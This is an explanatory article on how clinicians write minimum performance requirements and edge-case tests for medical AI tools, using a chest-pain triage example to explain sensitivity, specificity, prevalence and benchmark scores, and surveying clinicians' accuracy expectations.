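# How clinicians set minimum performance and edge cases for AI tools before adopting them

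## Sensitivity, specificity and the other measures a requirement is written in

Hospitals and medical practices now buy artificial intelligence (AI) tools that read scans, estimate risks, sort patients by urgency and draft clinical text. Before adopting one, clinicians can write down the lowest performance they will accept and the difficult cases that need separate testing. Most of the vocabulary for this predates AI. It comes from the study of diagnostic tests, such as blood tests and X-rays, and carries over with few changes.

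A vendor might offer a chest pain triage tool to a clinic where general practitioners (GPs) see urgent patients at night and at weekends. The tool uses a patient's age, symptoms and heart tracing to flag people who should go to hospital at once. The clinic mainly fears acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a group of emergencies, including heart attack, in which the heart muscle suddenly loses blood supply. GPs find ACS hard to recognise. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* (Melessen, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPs in the Netherlands send 40–70% of patients with chest pain to the emergency department and still miss 8–19% of ACS cases at first. A tool could improve on that or make it worse. The GPs therefore need to ask the vendor how often it is acceptable for the tool to be wrong, and on which patients it must not be wrong.

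A performance floor is the lowest performance, fixed in advance, at which clinicians will accept a tool for a stated use. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, call this "minimally acceptable criteria" and want researchers to set them before a study begins. They argue that without a figure fixed beforehand, researchers can easily present a mediocre result as a useful one. A score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items developers use to compare models, does not come with such a minimum.

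The second question is about edge cases, meaning difficult, rare or atypical cases on which a tool may fail although it does well on ordinary ones. *Chest Pain Evaluation*, the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary of the American cardiology guideline, notes that women, older patients and people with diabetes more often have nausea, fatigue and breathlessness along with chest pain. The guideline also tells doctors to rule out aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). A tool built only to find ACS could correctly report that a patient doesn't have it, and so clear someone who is dying of a torn aorta. The guideline no longer uses the word "atypical" for chest pain, because patients can take it to mean harmless, but in a test plan it means only that a case is unlike most others.

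*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) suggests sorting AI tools by what they do in the clinic. Image readers look for disease in scans, retinal photographs or pictures of skin lesions. Risk scores estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis. Triage tools set the order in which patients are seen. Language models draft notes and letters or advise doctors and patients. Software for scheduling and billing raises other questions. The measures below apply directly to the first three kinds, whose output is a yes or no about a patient, or a number that someone turns into one. Before the measures can be applied to free text, someone has to decide what counts as an error.

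### The two-by-two table

Suppose the tool has assessed 1,000 patients, and the clinic later learns which of them had the disease. Every patient then falls into one of four groups.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the patient** | 180 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 260 |
| **Tool does not flag the patient** | 20 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 740 |
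| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Two of the basic measures come from reading down the columns:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 180 ÷ 200, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag: 720 ÷ 800, also 90%.

The other two come from reading across the rows:

- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the tool's positive results that are correct: 180 ÷ 260, or 69%.
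- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its negative results that are correct: 720 ÷ 740, or 97%.

A GP with a patient in the room knows the row of the table, because the tool has either flagged the patient or not, but doesn't yet know the column, which is whether the patient has the condition. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe sensitivity and specificity as looking back in time and the predictive values as looking forward in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic.

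Vendors often quote overall accuracy instead, which is the share of all patients the tool got right (here, 900 out of 1,000). This figure treats misses and false alarms as equally serious, but for chest pain a false alarm means a trip to hospital and a miss can be fatal. The American Medical Association (AMA) therefore tells physicians in its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) to be wary of a single headline figure that hides the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

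The columns of the table come from the reference standard, which is the finding or judgment that testers treat as the truth when they score a tool, such as a biopsy, a laboratory result or the verdict of an expert panel. Choosing a standard is difficult for chest pain in general practice, because patients who go home never have the hospital tests that would confirm or rule out a heart problem. Melessen and colleagues, who are testing a fingerstick blood test for these patients, wait six weeks and then count as positive anyone who has had ACS, needed urgent treatment to reopen a heart artery, or died. A panel that does not see the blood test result makes the decision. The same tool gets different numbers under a different standard. Sepsis is a well-known example, as Abdelqader and colleagues point out, because billing codes, doctors' notes and treatment records each identify a different set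 of patients.

### Cut-offs and the area under the curve

Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the value above which the score counts as a flag. The cut-off in use is called the operating point, and it fixes the tool's sensitivity and specificity. Moving it raises one and lowers the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prostate cancer marker, the level of a protein in the blood divided by the volume of the prostate. With a cut-off of 0.05, the marker flags 99.6% of men who have a significant cancer but clears only 3% of men who do not. At 0.08, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 16%. At 0.15, they are 72% and 57%.

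A minimum for sensitivity alone is therefore nearly useless. Any vendor can meet it by lowering the cut-off, and a tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Korevaar and colleagues conclude that a requirement must set minimums for both sensitivity and specificity, and that a tool passes only if it meets both. The two minimums can be far apart. In their example, a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity could be well worth having, since it would spare almost a third of healthy patients further tests and miss one sick patient in a thousand.

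The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a score's performance across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the cut-off moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is a fair measure of how well a score ranks patients, but it doesn't measure how the tool performs at the one cut-off the clinic will use, or whether the tool's predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk a cancer model produces by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk under 1%. They hold that no AUC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

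The property missing in that example is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk will turn out to have the disease. Calibration matters most for risk scores, where doctors act on the percentage itself.

### The same tool among different patients

In the table above, 20% of the patients had the disease. That share is the prevalence, and the predictive values depend on it heavily. As a formula:

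PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Keep sensitivity and specificity at 90%, keep the 1,000 patients, and change only how many of them are ill.

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have it | 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 45 | 9 |
| Missed | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 | 99 |
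| PPV | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| NPV | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

At 20% prevalence, roughly two flags in three are correct. At 1%, one in twelve is correct, and doctors who meet eleven false alarms for every real case may well stop checking the flags. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because it stays at 90% in every column. At 1% prevalence, a program that never flags anyone would be 99% accurate, a problem that *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes for rare conditions.

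The chest-pain clinic could easily make this mistake. *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care* (van den Bulk, Petrus and colleagues, 2023) reports that ACS is the cause in 4–7% of patients who see a GP about chest pain, but in 10–20% of those whom GPs refer to hospital. A vendor who tested the tool on referred patients could honestly quote a PPV near the one in the left-hand column, while the clinic would get a PPV closer to the one in the middle column.

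Prevalence also complicates the term "miss rate", so a minimum requirement has to specify which group of patients the rate is a percentage of. Most emergency physicians regard a miss rate under 1% as acceptable for chest pain, according to Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*. In the middle column, the tool misses 5 patients who have the disease. They are about 0.6% of the 860 patients it does not flag, which meets the 1% limit, but 10% of the 50 patients who have the disease, which is within the range that Dutch GPs already miss without any tool.

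The calculations so far have assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes, while Korevaar and colleagues argue that they typically vary with the setting and with how people use the test. The second view is the safer one for a buyer. A change of setting usually changes the kind of patient as well as the proportion who are ill, and a tool trained on hospital cases may be less sensitive to the earlier and milder cases a GP sees. A different population can therefore make a vendor's figures unreliable both by changing prevalence and by changing sensitivity and specificity themselves.

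Van Calster and colleagues go further and object to bare minimums altogether. They say a demand for "at least 90% sensitivity" can force very different cut-offs on different clinics, depending on specificity and prevalence. They want clinicians to choose the cut-off based on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. Their objection is sound when the minimum is a single percentage, but much weaker against the kind Korevaar and colleagues propose, where clinicians set both sensitivity and specificity for one use and one expected prevalence, after weighing what each error does to a patient. It is still a reason not to copy a minimum from one clinic to another.

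### The parts of a complete requirement

A performance floor means little without a named population and use. A full requirement has seven parts, and the right-hand column gives an example of each for the chest-pain clinic.

| Part | Chest-pain clinic |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag patients who should go to the emergency department now; a GP still sees everyone |
| Population | Adults with new chest pain at an out-of-hours GP clinic, about 5% of whom have ACS |
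| Measure | Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the clinic will use, against events within six weeks |
| Number | At least 98% sensitivity and at least 60% specificity |
| Comparator | The same GPs' judgment without the tool |
| Edge cases | Women, older patients and people with diabetes who have nausea or breathlessness; aortic dissection; pulmonary embolism |
| If the tool fails | GPs return to their present referral rule; a named person can switch the tool off |

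Clinicians need to define the task more precisely than product descriptions usually do. In radiology, for instance, software sold for triage only moves a scan up the queue. It does not mark findings on the image, and the AMA stresses that its output is not a diagnosis. A minimum performance level set for prioritizing scans would therefore be wrong for software that reads them.

The 98% sensitivity is the target Melessen and colleagues set when planning their trial, and the 60% specificity is invented. A tool with exactly these figures would send about 430 of every 1,000 patients to hospital and miss one of the 50 with ACS. Clinicians can also calculate such figures from the harm each type of error does. Either way, the clinic should state in the requirement how sure it wants to be that the tool meets them. A tool that catches 49 of 50 ACS patients in a test has a measured sensitivity of 98%,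 but with so few patients its true sensitivity could be as low as about 89%. Korevaar and colleagues would pass a tool only if the lower end of that margin of error is above the required minimum.

Comparing a tool with the clinic's existing method helps the clinic avoid paying for performance it already has. An AUC of 0.85 is less impressive if the existing risk score reaches 0.83 and is free, as Abdelqader and colleagues point out. The fairest comparison is often between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it.

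Requirements list edge cases separately because an overall average can hide poor performance on them. If 5 of the 50 ACS patients had diabetes and the tool missed only one patient, who was among those 5, its overall sensitivity would still be 98%, but its sensitivity among people with diabetes would be 80%. The AMA treats it as a warning sign when a vendor lists no exclusions and no untested edge cases.

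"Fails" in the last row covers two events. The tool may stop working in the middle of a shift, so staff need a procedure they already know. Or it may keep working but perform below the floor, which nobody will notice unless someone is assigned to check. For the second case, Abdelqader and colleagues advise clinicians to ask the vendor, before signing anything, for a documented way to modify the tool or turn it off.

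## How a clinical requirement differs from a benchmark score

A vendor may answer a requirement like the clinic's with a benchmark result, such as 96% correct on a set of medical cases or first place among 22 models. A tool can achieve either and still fall well short of the requirement. To judge such a result, a buyer needs to know how the benchmark's makers chose the questions and marked the answers.

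### How developers test medical language models

For AI tools that read images or calculate risk scores, a benchmark is usually a stored set of scans or records with known diagnoses. Language models write free text, which is harder to mark, so developers first tested them on exam questions. MedQA, one of the best-known sets, uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which a program can mark instantly. But each question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, while a clinician seeing a patient has to work out both.

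The best models now do so well on medical knowledge questions that the scores barely separate them. *InclusionMed* (2026) collected 388 candidate medical benchmarks and ran a shortlist of eight on the same eight models. It dropped three sets of medical knowledge questions because the scores had bunched near the top.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses conversations instead. Its 262 doctors, from 60 countries, created 5,000 realistic scenarios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each scenario has a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading free-text answers, and there are about 48,000 criteria in all. A rubric for a message about sudden chest pain might give points for telling the person to call an ambulance and take points off for suggesting a wait until morning. A model called an AI judge grades each answer against the rubric.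 OpenAI found that its judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, which is more reassuring if agreement between the doctors was high.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, describes how OpenAI's team started from 15,079 conversations and kept 525. The team deliberately made the selection hard. In about a third of the examples, physicians were looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to Becker's in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

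The scores below are OpenAI's own. The top two come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the other three come from an earlier release, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

| Who or what answered | HealthBench Professional score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
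| GPT-5.4 by itself | 48.1 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's 21-point lead over physicians is large enough to take seriously. Its score of 64.7 is an average of rubric points on unusually hard conversations, corrected for length, so it does not mean that the model handles 65% of patients correctly. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Without that deduction, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2.

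In the two GPT-5.4 rows, the product built around the model raised its score by 11 points. A clinic offered a different product that "runs on GPT-5.4" therefore can't assume either score applies.

### Averages, and the errors inside them

Suppose 5% of the cases in a benchmark are atypical. A tool gets 97.9% of the ordinary cases right and 60% of the atypical ones. Its overall score is:

0.95 × 97.9% + 0.05 × 60% = 96%

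A tool that makes 20 errors among 950 ordinary cases and another 20 among 50 atypical ones is right 96% of the time overall. A rival that is right 96% of the time on both kinds gets the same benchmark score, with 38 errors among the ordinary cases and only 2 among the atypical ones. A clinic worried about torn aortas would much prefer the rival. Developers also have little reason to improve a tool on atypical cases when it is judged by its average, because one extra percentage point on the ordinary cases raises the score as much as 19 points on the atypical ones. A clinical requirement avoids this problem by setting a separate minimum for each danger, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a shortfall.

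A buyer who looks only at a model's overall benchmark score can miss a serious weakness in one area. *InclusionMed* combines five benchmarks into an overall index and also breaks down the HealthBench Professional results by subject. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of 22 models on the index. It scored 59.5 on medical understanding, close to GPT-6 Astra's 63.7, but 21.0 on safety and ethics, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. Some of these categories may contain few tasks, and *InclusionMed* acknowledges that reporting the number of tasks in each would make the comparison clearer.

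Averaging can also hide a dangerous omission within a single answer. HealthBench uses what *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, calls compensatory scoring, in which points won on one criterion make up for points lost on another. A reply about chest pain could be clear, kind and well organised, fail to mention calling an ambulance, and still get a respectable score. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to cover every required part. PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks in simulated patient records, similarly counts a task as a success only if the model passes all of its checkpoints. These stricter rules are much closer to how clinicians judge danger, provided that the required items are the right ones.

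Some errors also matter more than others. Suppose two tools are tested on 1,000 of the clinic's chest pain patients, 50 of whom have ACS.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| ACS patients missed | 1 | 20 |
| Patients sent to hospital unnecessarily | 99 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94% |

Tool B is more accurate. Choosing it over Tool A would spare 59 people an unnecessary trip to hospital but miss 19 more cases. That is a good exchange only if a missed case is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and few GPs would say that about ACS.

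### One cut-off, on the clinic's own patients

An AUC is also an average, and it includes cut-offs at which no clinic would run the tool. Two tools can therefore change places depending on where the cut-off falls, as in this invented example:

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 60% | 93% | 98% |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 90% | 75% | 45% |

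Tool D meets the chest-pain clinic's minimum of 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Tool C has a higher AUC but does not meet that minimum. A service that could send only a few patients to hospital, and so needed 90% specificity, should choose Tool C.

Even with the right cut-off, test results are misleading if the test patients differ from the clinic's. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the Epic Sepsis Model. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) cites an outside test in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Hospitals could have found this out through local validation, which means measuring a tool on the patients, equipment and records of the site that will use it.

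Benchmarks for language models also cover a narrow range of countries. The five in the *InclusionMed* index contain 1,034 tasks. The team could identify a country for 338 of them, and it was the United States for 318. A Dutch clinic works with different guidelines and referral rules, so a model whose answers fully match the American ones could still give the clinic's GPs bad advice.

### Rivals, doctors and unanswered cases

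Benchmarks rank tools against each other, so there is always a winner, even if no tool is good enough. Gemini 4 Argon came first in the *InclusionMed* index with 49.1 points out of 100. On the index's one set of administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment, the best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Ranks also depend on what the test measures. GPT-6 Luna, for example, came 8th in reasoning but 20th in carrying out tasks.

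The clinic compares a tool with its own GPs. The tool would be worth the money only if it clearly improved on their present judgment, whether it ranked first or fifth on a benchmark.

The physician baseline on HealthBench Professional comes closer to such a comparison, but it compares the model with doctors rather than testing doctors who use the model, as they would in the clinic. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test with the same limitation. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel compared these with replies from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians'. This is good evidence about the quality of the text, but it doesn't show what happens when a GP reads it with a patient waiting.

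Doctors using a tool can do worse than the tool alone. Suppose the chest pain tool flags 98% of ACS patients, and GPs who are tired of false alarms overrule one correct flag in ten. Only about 88% of ACS patients then go to hospital on the tool's advice. Doctors and the tool can also do better together, if GPs catch patients the tool missed. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's early HealthBench tests, doctors could improve on the answers of models from September 2024, though those models are now more than two years old. A requirement for a tool that supports doctors should therefore include a test of doctors using it.

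Finally, the tool gives no answer in some cases, because the heart tracing is too noisy or the software times out. Suppose this happens to 5 of the 50 ACS patients, and the tool flags 44 of the other 45. Sensitivity is 98% if the vendor leaves out the five, but 88% if the clinic counts them as missed. The clinic could instead send every patient with an unreadable tracing to hospital. Sensitivity is then 98% again, but if a tenth of the 950 patients without ACS also have unreadable tracings, up to 95 more people go to hospital unnecessarily. The clinic should choose one of these rules before the test and write it into the requirement. Benchmarks can also count missing answers as failures, as *InclusionMed* did with time-outs and runs that remained invalid after retries.

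### What trials of cleared devices have measured

A vendor may cite official clearance instead of a benchmark score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require a new prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study.

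Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a public trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A test of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

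The count has limits. The researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies, and manufacturers may hold results they have never published. The researchers also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may be no better tested. The figure of 34 may itself be too high, since the review's own breakdown classes four of these trials as retrospective. Without a trial, a hospital usually can't look up whether a device helps patients, though the lack of a trial doesn't show that the device fails.

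Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main measure. This matters less to a clinic with a performance floor, because the floor is itself written in sensitivity and specificity. The limited data on specific patient groups is a bigger problem. Only 9 trials reported results for any subgroup, and most of those looked at age or sex. Among the cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant women. A clinic that wants figures for its edge cases will therefore rarely find them in a published trial and will have to ask the vendor or collect them itself.

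### What clinicians want to know beyond the AUC

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels interviewed 8 clinicians and 8 people who develop or introduce medical AI about what information should come with a tool. The interviews took place in late 2024, and all the clinicians worked in Dutch academic or specialised hospitals.

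Clinicians and AI experts both wanted more than an AUC. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is not a good model if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Participants suggested reporting results as false positives and false negatives, which doctors already know from their training. The AI experts also wanted tools to show how uncertain each prediction is, so that doctors can tell when a case is an edge case for the model.

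Clinicians asked just as insistently who was in the training data and who had been left out, so that they could compare their own patients with those the model was trained on. Mingels describes a Dutch breast cancer tool designed to estimate the risk of recurrence in women who had already finished treatment. Doctors used it to choose a first treatment instead, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate.

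Each participant then looked at three existing formats for describing a model.

| Format | What it is | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Model Card | A one- or two-page summary, written mainly for other developers | Liked least |
| Model Facts | A short sheet for clinicians, modelled on the fact boxes for medicines | First page liked most, but it lacked the size and make-up of the training data |
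| TRIPOD-AI | A checklist for research papers on prediction models | Covered the training data, but parts were too technical |

No format was enough by itself. Participants also found the limitations sections, where edge cases would go, often vague. This may be because, as one AI expert said, developers without clinical training find it hard to judge which limitations are critical.

This small study of volunteers cannot show how common these views are. Of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited, 18 did not take part, and everyone saw the three formats in the same order. But one clinician, who could work out what the performance figures meant, pointed to a problem that better paperwork would not fix: "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not". A fact sheet can report a sensitivity of 93%, but whether that is enough depends on the clinic's patients and on what happens to those the tool misses,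 so the people who will use the tool have to set the minimum. The medical AI researcher Xiao Liu made a related point on a 2026 podcast from the journal NEJM AI, describing reporting guidelines as tools for transparency rather than prescriptions.

### How much a high score should count

Benchmarks are cheaper to run than clinical studies and pose no risk to patients. *InclusionMed* estimated that one attempt at a task cost an average of about 6 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 for Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone with some programming skill can rerun HealthBench using the free code in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* package, and the results are comparable because every model gets the same questions.

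These advantages have limits. Only 104 of the 388 benchmarks in the audit came with enough material for others to rerun them directly. Small set-up errors also change results. Vellum, a software company, listed GPT-6 Astra's launch score on HealthBench Professional as 63.4. OpenAI later found a misconfiguration in its health tests and now gives 64.7. A difference of one or two points is therefore a poor reason to choose one tool over another.

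OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional and sells models that do well on it. *MDIA* warns of conflicts of interest when a benchmark's issuer is also a vendor. *InclusionMed* ran the benchmark independently, and among the ten models it broke down by specialty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all six specialties named. A faulty or flattering run by OpenAI is therefore unlikely to explain the model's lead, but the questions and rubrics could still favor OpenAI's models.

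The more often inadequate tools also get good scores, the less a good score should raise a clinic's confidence. Suppose 30 of every 100 tools on the market would meet the clinic's performance floor. The table uses invented figures for three benchmarks to show how seeing a tool's score changes the 30% chance that it meets the floor.

| Benchmark | Adequate tools that score high | Inadequate tools that score high | Chance the tool is adequate after a high score | After a low score |
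|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every tool does well | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |
| Harder, but unlike the clinic's work | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Hard and close to the clinic's work | 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |

In the middle row, 28.5 adequate tools and 42 inadequate ones score high, so 28.5 ÷ 70.5, or 40%, of the high scorers are adequate. A high score therefore raises the probability that a tool is adequate only from 30% to 40%, which is hardly a reason to buy it, while a low score reduces it to 5%, which is a good reason to stop considering the tool. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for rejecting tools than for choosing them. A benchmark on which nearly all tools do well is poor even for rejection, because fewer than 4 tools in 100 get a low score.

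Examination questions now belong in the top row, and the original HealthBench is moving towards it. OpenAI says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", the point at which differences between the best models are mostly chance, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. In OpenAI's internal testing, gains on the Professional version predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the original did. This counts in the newer benchmark's favour, but those tests were also evaluations of models, so they don't show how a model would perform with a clinic's own patients, which the clinic needs to know.

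Even in the bottom row, one in three high-scoring tools would fall short of the clinic's minimum. *InclusionMed* recommends using detailed benchmark results to narrow the list of candidates, then validating a model in the setting where people will use it. The chest-pain clinic could discard the tools with the weakest published scores, write down the sensitivity and specificity it requires, and then test the remaining two or three on its own past patients.

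## How accurate clinicians say AI must be

The most direct way to set a minimum performance level is to ask the people who will use the tool what they would accept. Researchers have asked clinicians this about AI since at least 2019, and about chest pain for longer. Clinicians usually want high performance, often higher than their own. Their answers also vary with the wording of the question, so a clinic that wants to use a number from a survey needs to know how the researchers got it.

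### The Swedish survey

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and about 155 other adults (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: triage of chest pain, triage of sore throat, and detection of a heart attack on an ECG (a heart tracing). For each task, the researchers stated how well humans do it now, then asked respondents for the largest number of cases an AI could miss, or refer unnecessarily, and still be acceptable.

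| Chest pain triage | Nurse | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Physicians wanted a sensitivity of 95% and the public wanted 100%, compared with the nurse's 84%. Both groups wanted a specificity of 50%, compared with the nurse's 34%. They also wanted AI to outperform humans at the other two tasks. Many existing systems fall short of these levels, according to Arvidsson and colleagues, although newer research is narrowing the gap.

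The public's minimum also limits unnecessary referrals, so a tool could not meet it by flagging everyone. No test can confirm a sensitivity of 100%. If a tool caught all 300 emergencies in a test, clinicians could conclude only that its true sensitivity is probably above about 99%. A clinic that wants to respect the public's wish could require a tool to miss no emergencies in a test that includes at least 300.

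The physicians' 95% may seem low to a clinic considering 98%. The next table applies the Swedish figures to the out-of-hours clinic, where 50 of every 1,000 patients with chest pain have ACS.

| Per 1,000 patients | Nurse | Physicians' minimum | Public's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS patients missed | 8 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Patients sent to hospital unnecessarily | 627 | 475 | 475 |
| Share of patients not sent who have ACS | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0% |

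At the physicians' minimum, only 1 in 200 of the patients who stay out of hospital would have ACS. The bigger problem for this clinic is unnecessary referrals. The nurse in the Swedish example refers two-thirds of the patients who don't need it, and GPs can do much better. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, a study of chest pain in urgent primary care, GPs urgently referred 26 of the 32 patients who had a major cardiac event within six weeks. Their sensitivity of 81% was slightly below the nurse's, but they urgently referred only 21% of the patients who had no such event (a specificity of 79%).

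If the clinic's GPs performed like that, they would find about 41 of the 50 ACS patients and send about 197 other people to hospital unnecessarily. A tool that only just met the Swedish physicians' minimum would find about 7 more ACS patients than the GPs but send about 280 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or roughly 40 for each extra case found. The Swedish physicians' minimum was for replacing that nurse, so it doesn't transfer to a clinic with different staff.

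### Levels set against specialists

Earlier surveys mostly asked how good AI should be compared with a specialist, without mentioning a percentage. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) questioned 632 eye, skin and imaging specialists in Australia and New Zealand in mid-2019, four in five of whom had never used AI at work. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) put similar questions to 161 German surgeons in 2021, using years of experience as the measure. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Australian dermatologists again in the spring of 2024 and received 122 replies.

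| Survey | Standard for AI | Share who want it for screening | Share who want it for helping specialists decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheetz and colleagues | Better than the average specialist | 64% | 80% |
| Pecqueux and colleagues | At least as good as a surgeon with more than 15 years' experience | 41% | 59% (treatment decisions) |
| Partridge and colleagues | Better than the average dermatologist | 61% | 70% |

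In all three, respondents were stricter about a tool that advises a specialist than about one that screens, even though a specialist can catch the tool's errors. They may have been comparing the tool with what it would replace. The screening question in the 2024 survey was about non-specialist health workers looking for melanoma. A tool as good as an average dermatologist would be a big improvement on those workers, but it would offer much less to an average dermatologist. The surgeons also had another reason to be strict, because their second question covered decisions to operate or prescribe, where an error does more direct harm than a mistaken flag.

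In the 2019 survey, 31% of dermatologists, 24% of radiologists and radiation oncologists, and 19% of ophthalmologists wanted a decision aid to be better than the best specialist. The share of dermatologists who wanted it to be at least as good as the best specialist fell from 63% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. Dermatologists may be relaxing their standards as they get used to AI, but the surveys included only 97 dermatologists in 2019 and 122 in 2024, so the fall could also be chance.

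Taken literally, only one dermatologist could meet the standard "at least as good as the best dermatologist". The standard is also hard to test, because the dermatologist who misses the fewest melanomas may be the one who removes the most harmless moles, so there may be no single best performer to measure. A clinic could still start from such an answer, but it would have to measure its own specialists' sensitivity and specificity on a set of cases and record the results.

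### Percentages and counts

Chu, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging*, asked radiologists in late 2020 to choose from five minimum sensitivities for a tool that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. The most common choices were 95% and 90%. Radiologists' own sensitivity in earlier studies ranged from 74% to 96%, which means many respondents wanted the tool to do better than some radiologists. Most also wanted it to find tumours of 5 mm, although radiologists miss nearly 40% of tumours under 2 cm.

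Adding up the answers gives the share of radiologists who would consider using a tool at each level.

| Sensitivity of the tool | Radiologists whose minimum it meets |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 85% | 24% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 99% | 100% |

A hospital can use a table like this to choose a minimum accuracy. If it chose 90% because most respondents accept that level, nearly half the department would still consider the tool inadequate. At 95%, about one in eight would.

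The answers about false positives are much less reliable. Chu and colleagues report that most radiologists wanted a specificity of 95%, but the respondents actually chose fewer than five false positives per cancer detected. The two are equivalent only when about one scan in 100 shows a cancer. The respondents' limit requires a specificity of about 99.5% if one scan in 1,000 shows a cancer, but only about 44% if one in ten does.

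Respondents to the survey accepted more false alarms when they had to weigh them against missed cancers. Only 17% thought a tool with 20 false alarms per 100 healthy pancreases would be useful. Yet when they ranked several combinations of sensitivity and specificity, their favourite was 99% sensitivity with 75% specificity, which means 25 false alarms per 100 healthy pancreases. Some respondents also seem to have misread a question, since 86% called a tool with five false alarms per 100 useful and only 73% said so of a tool with none.

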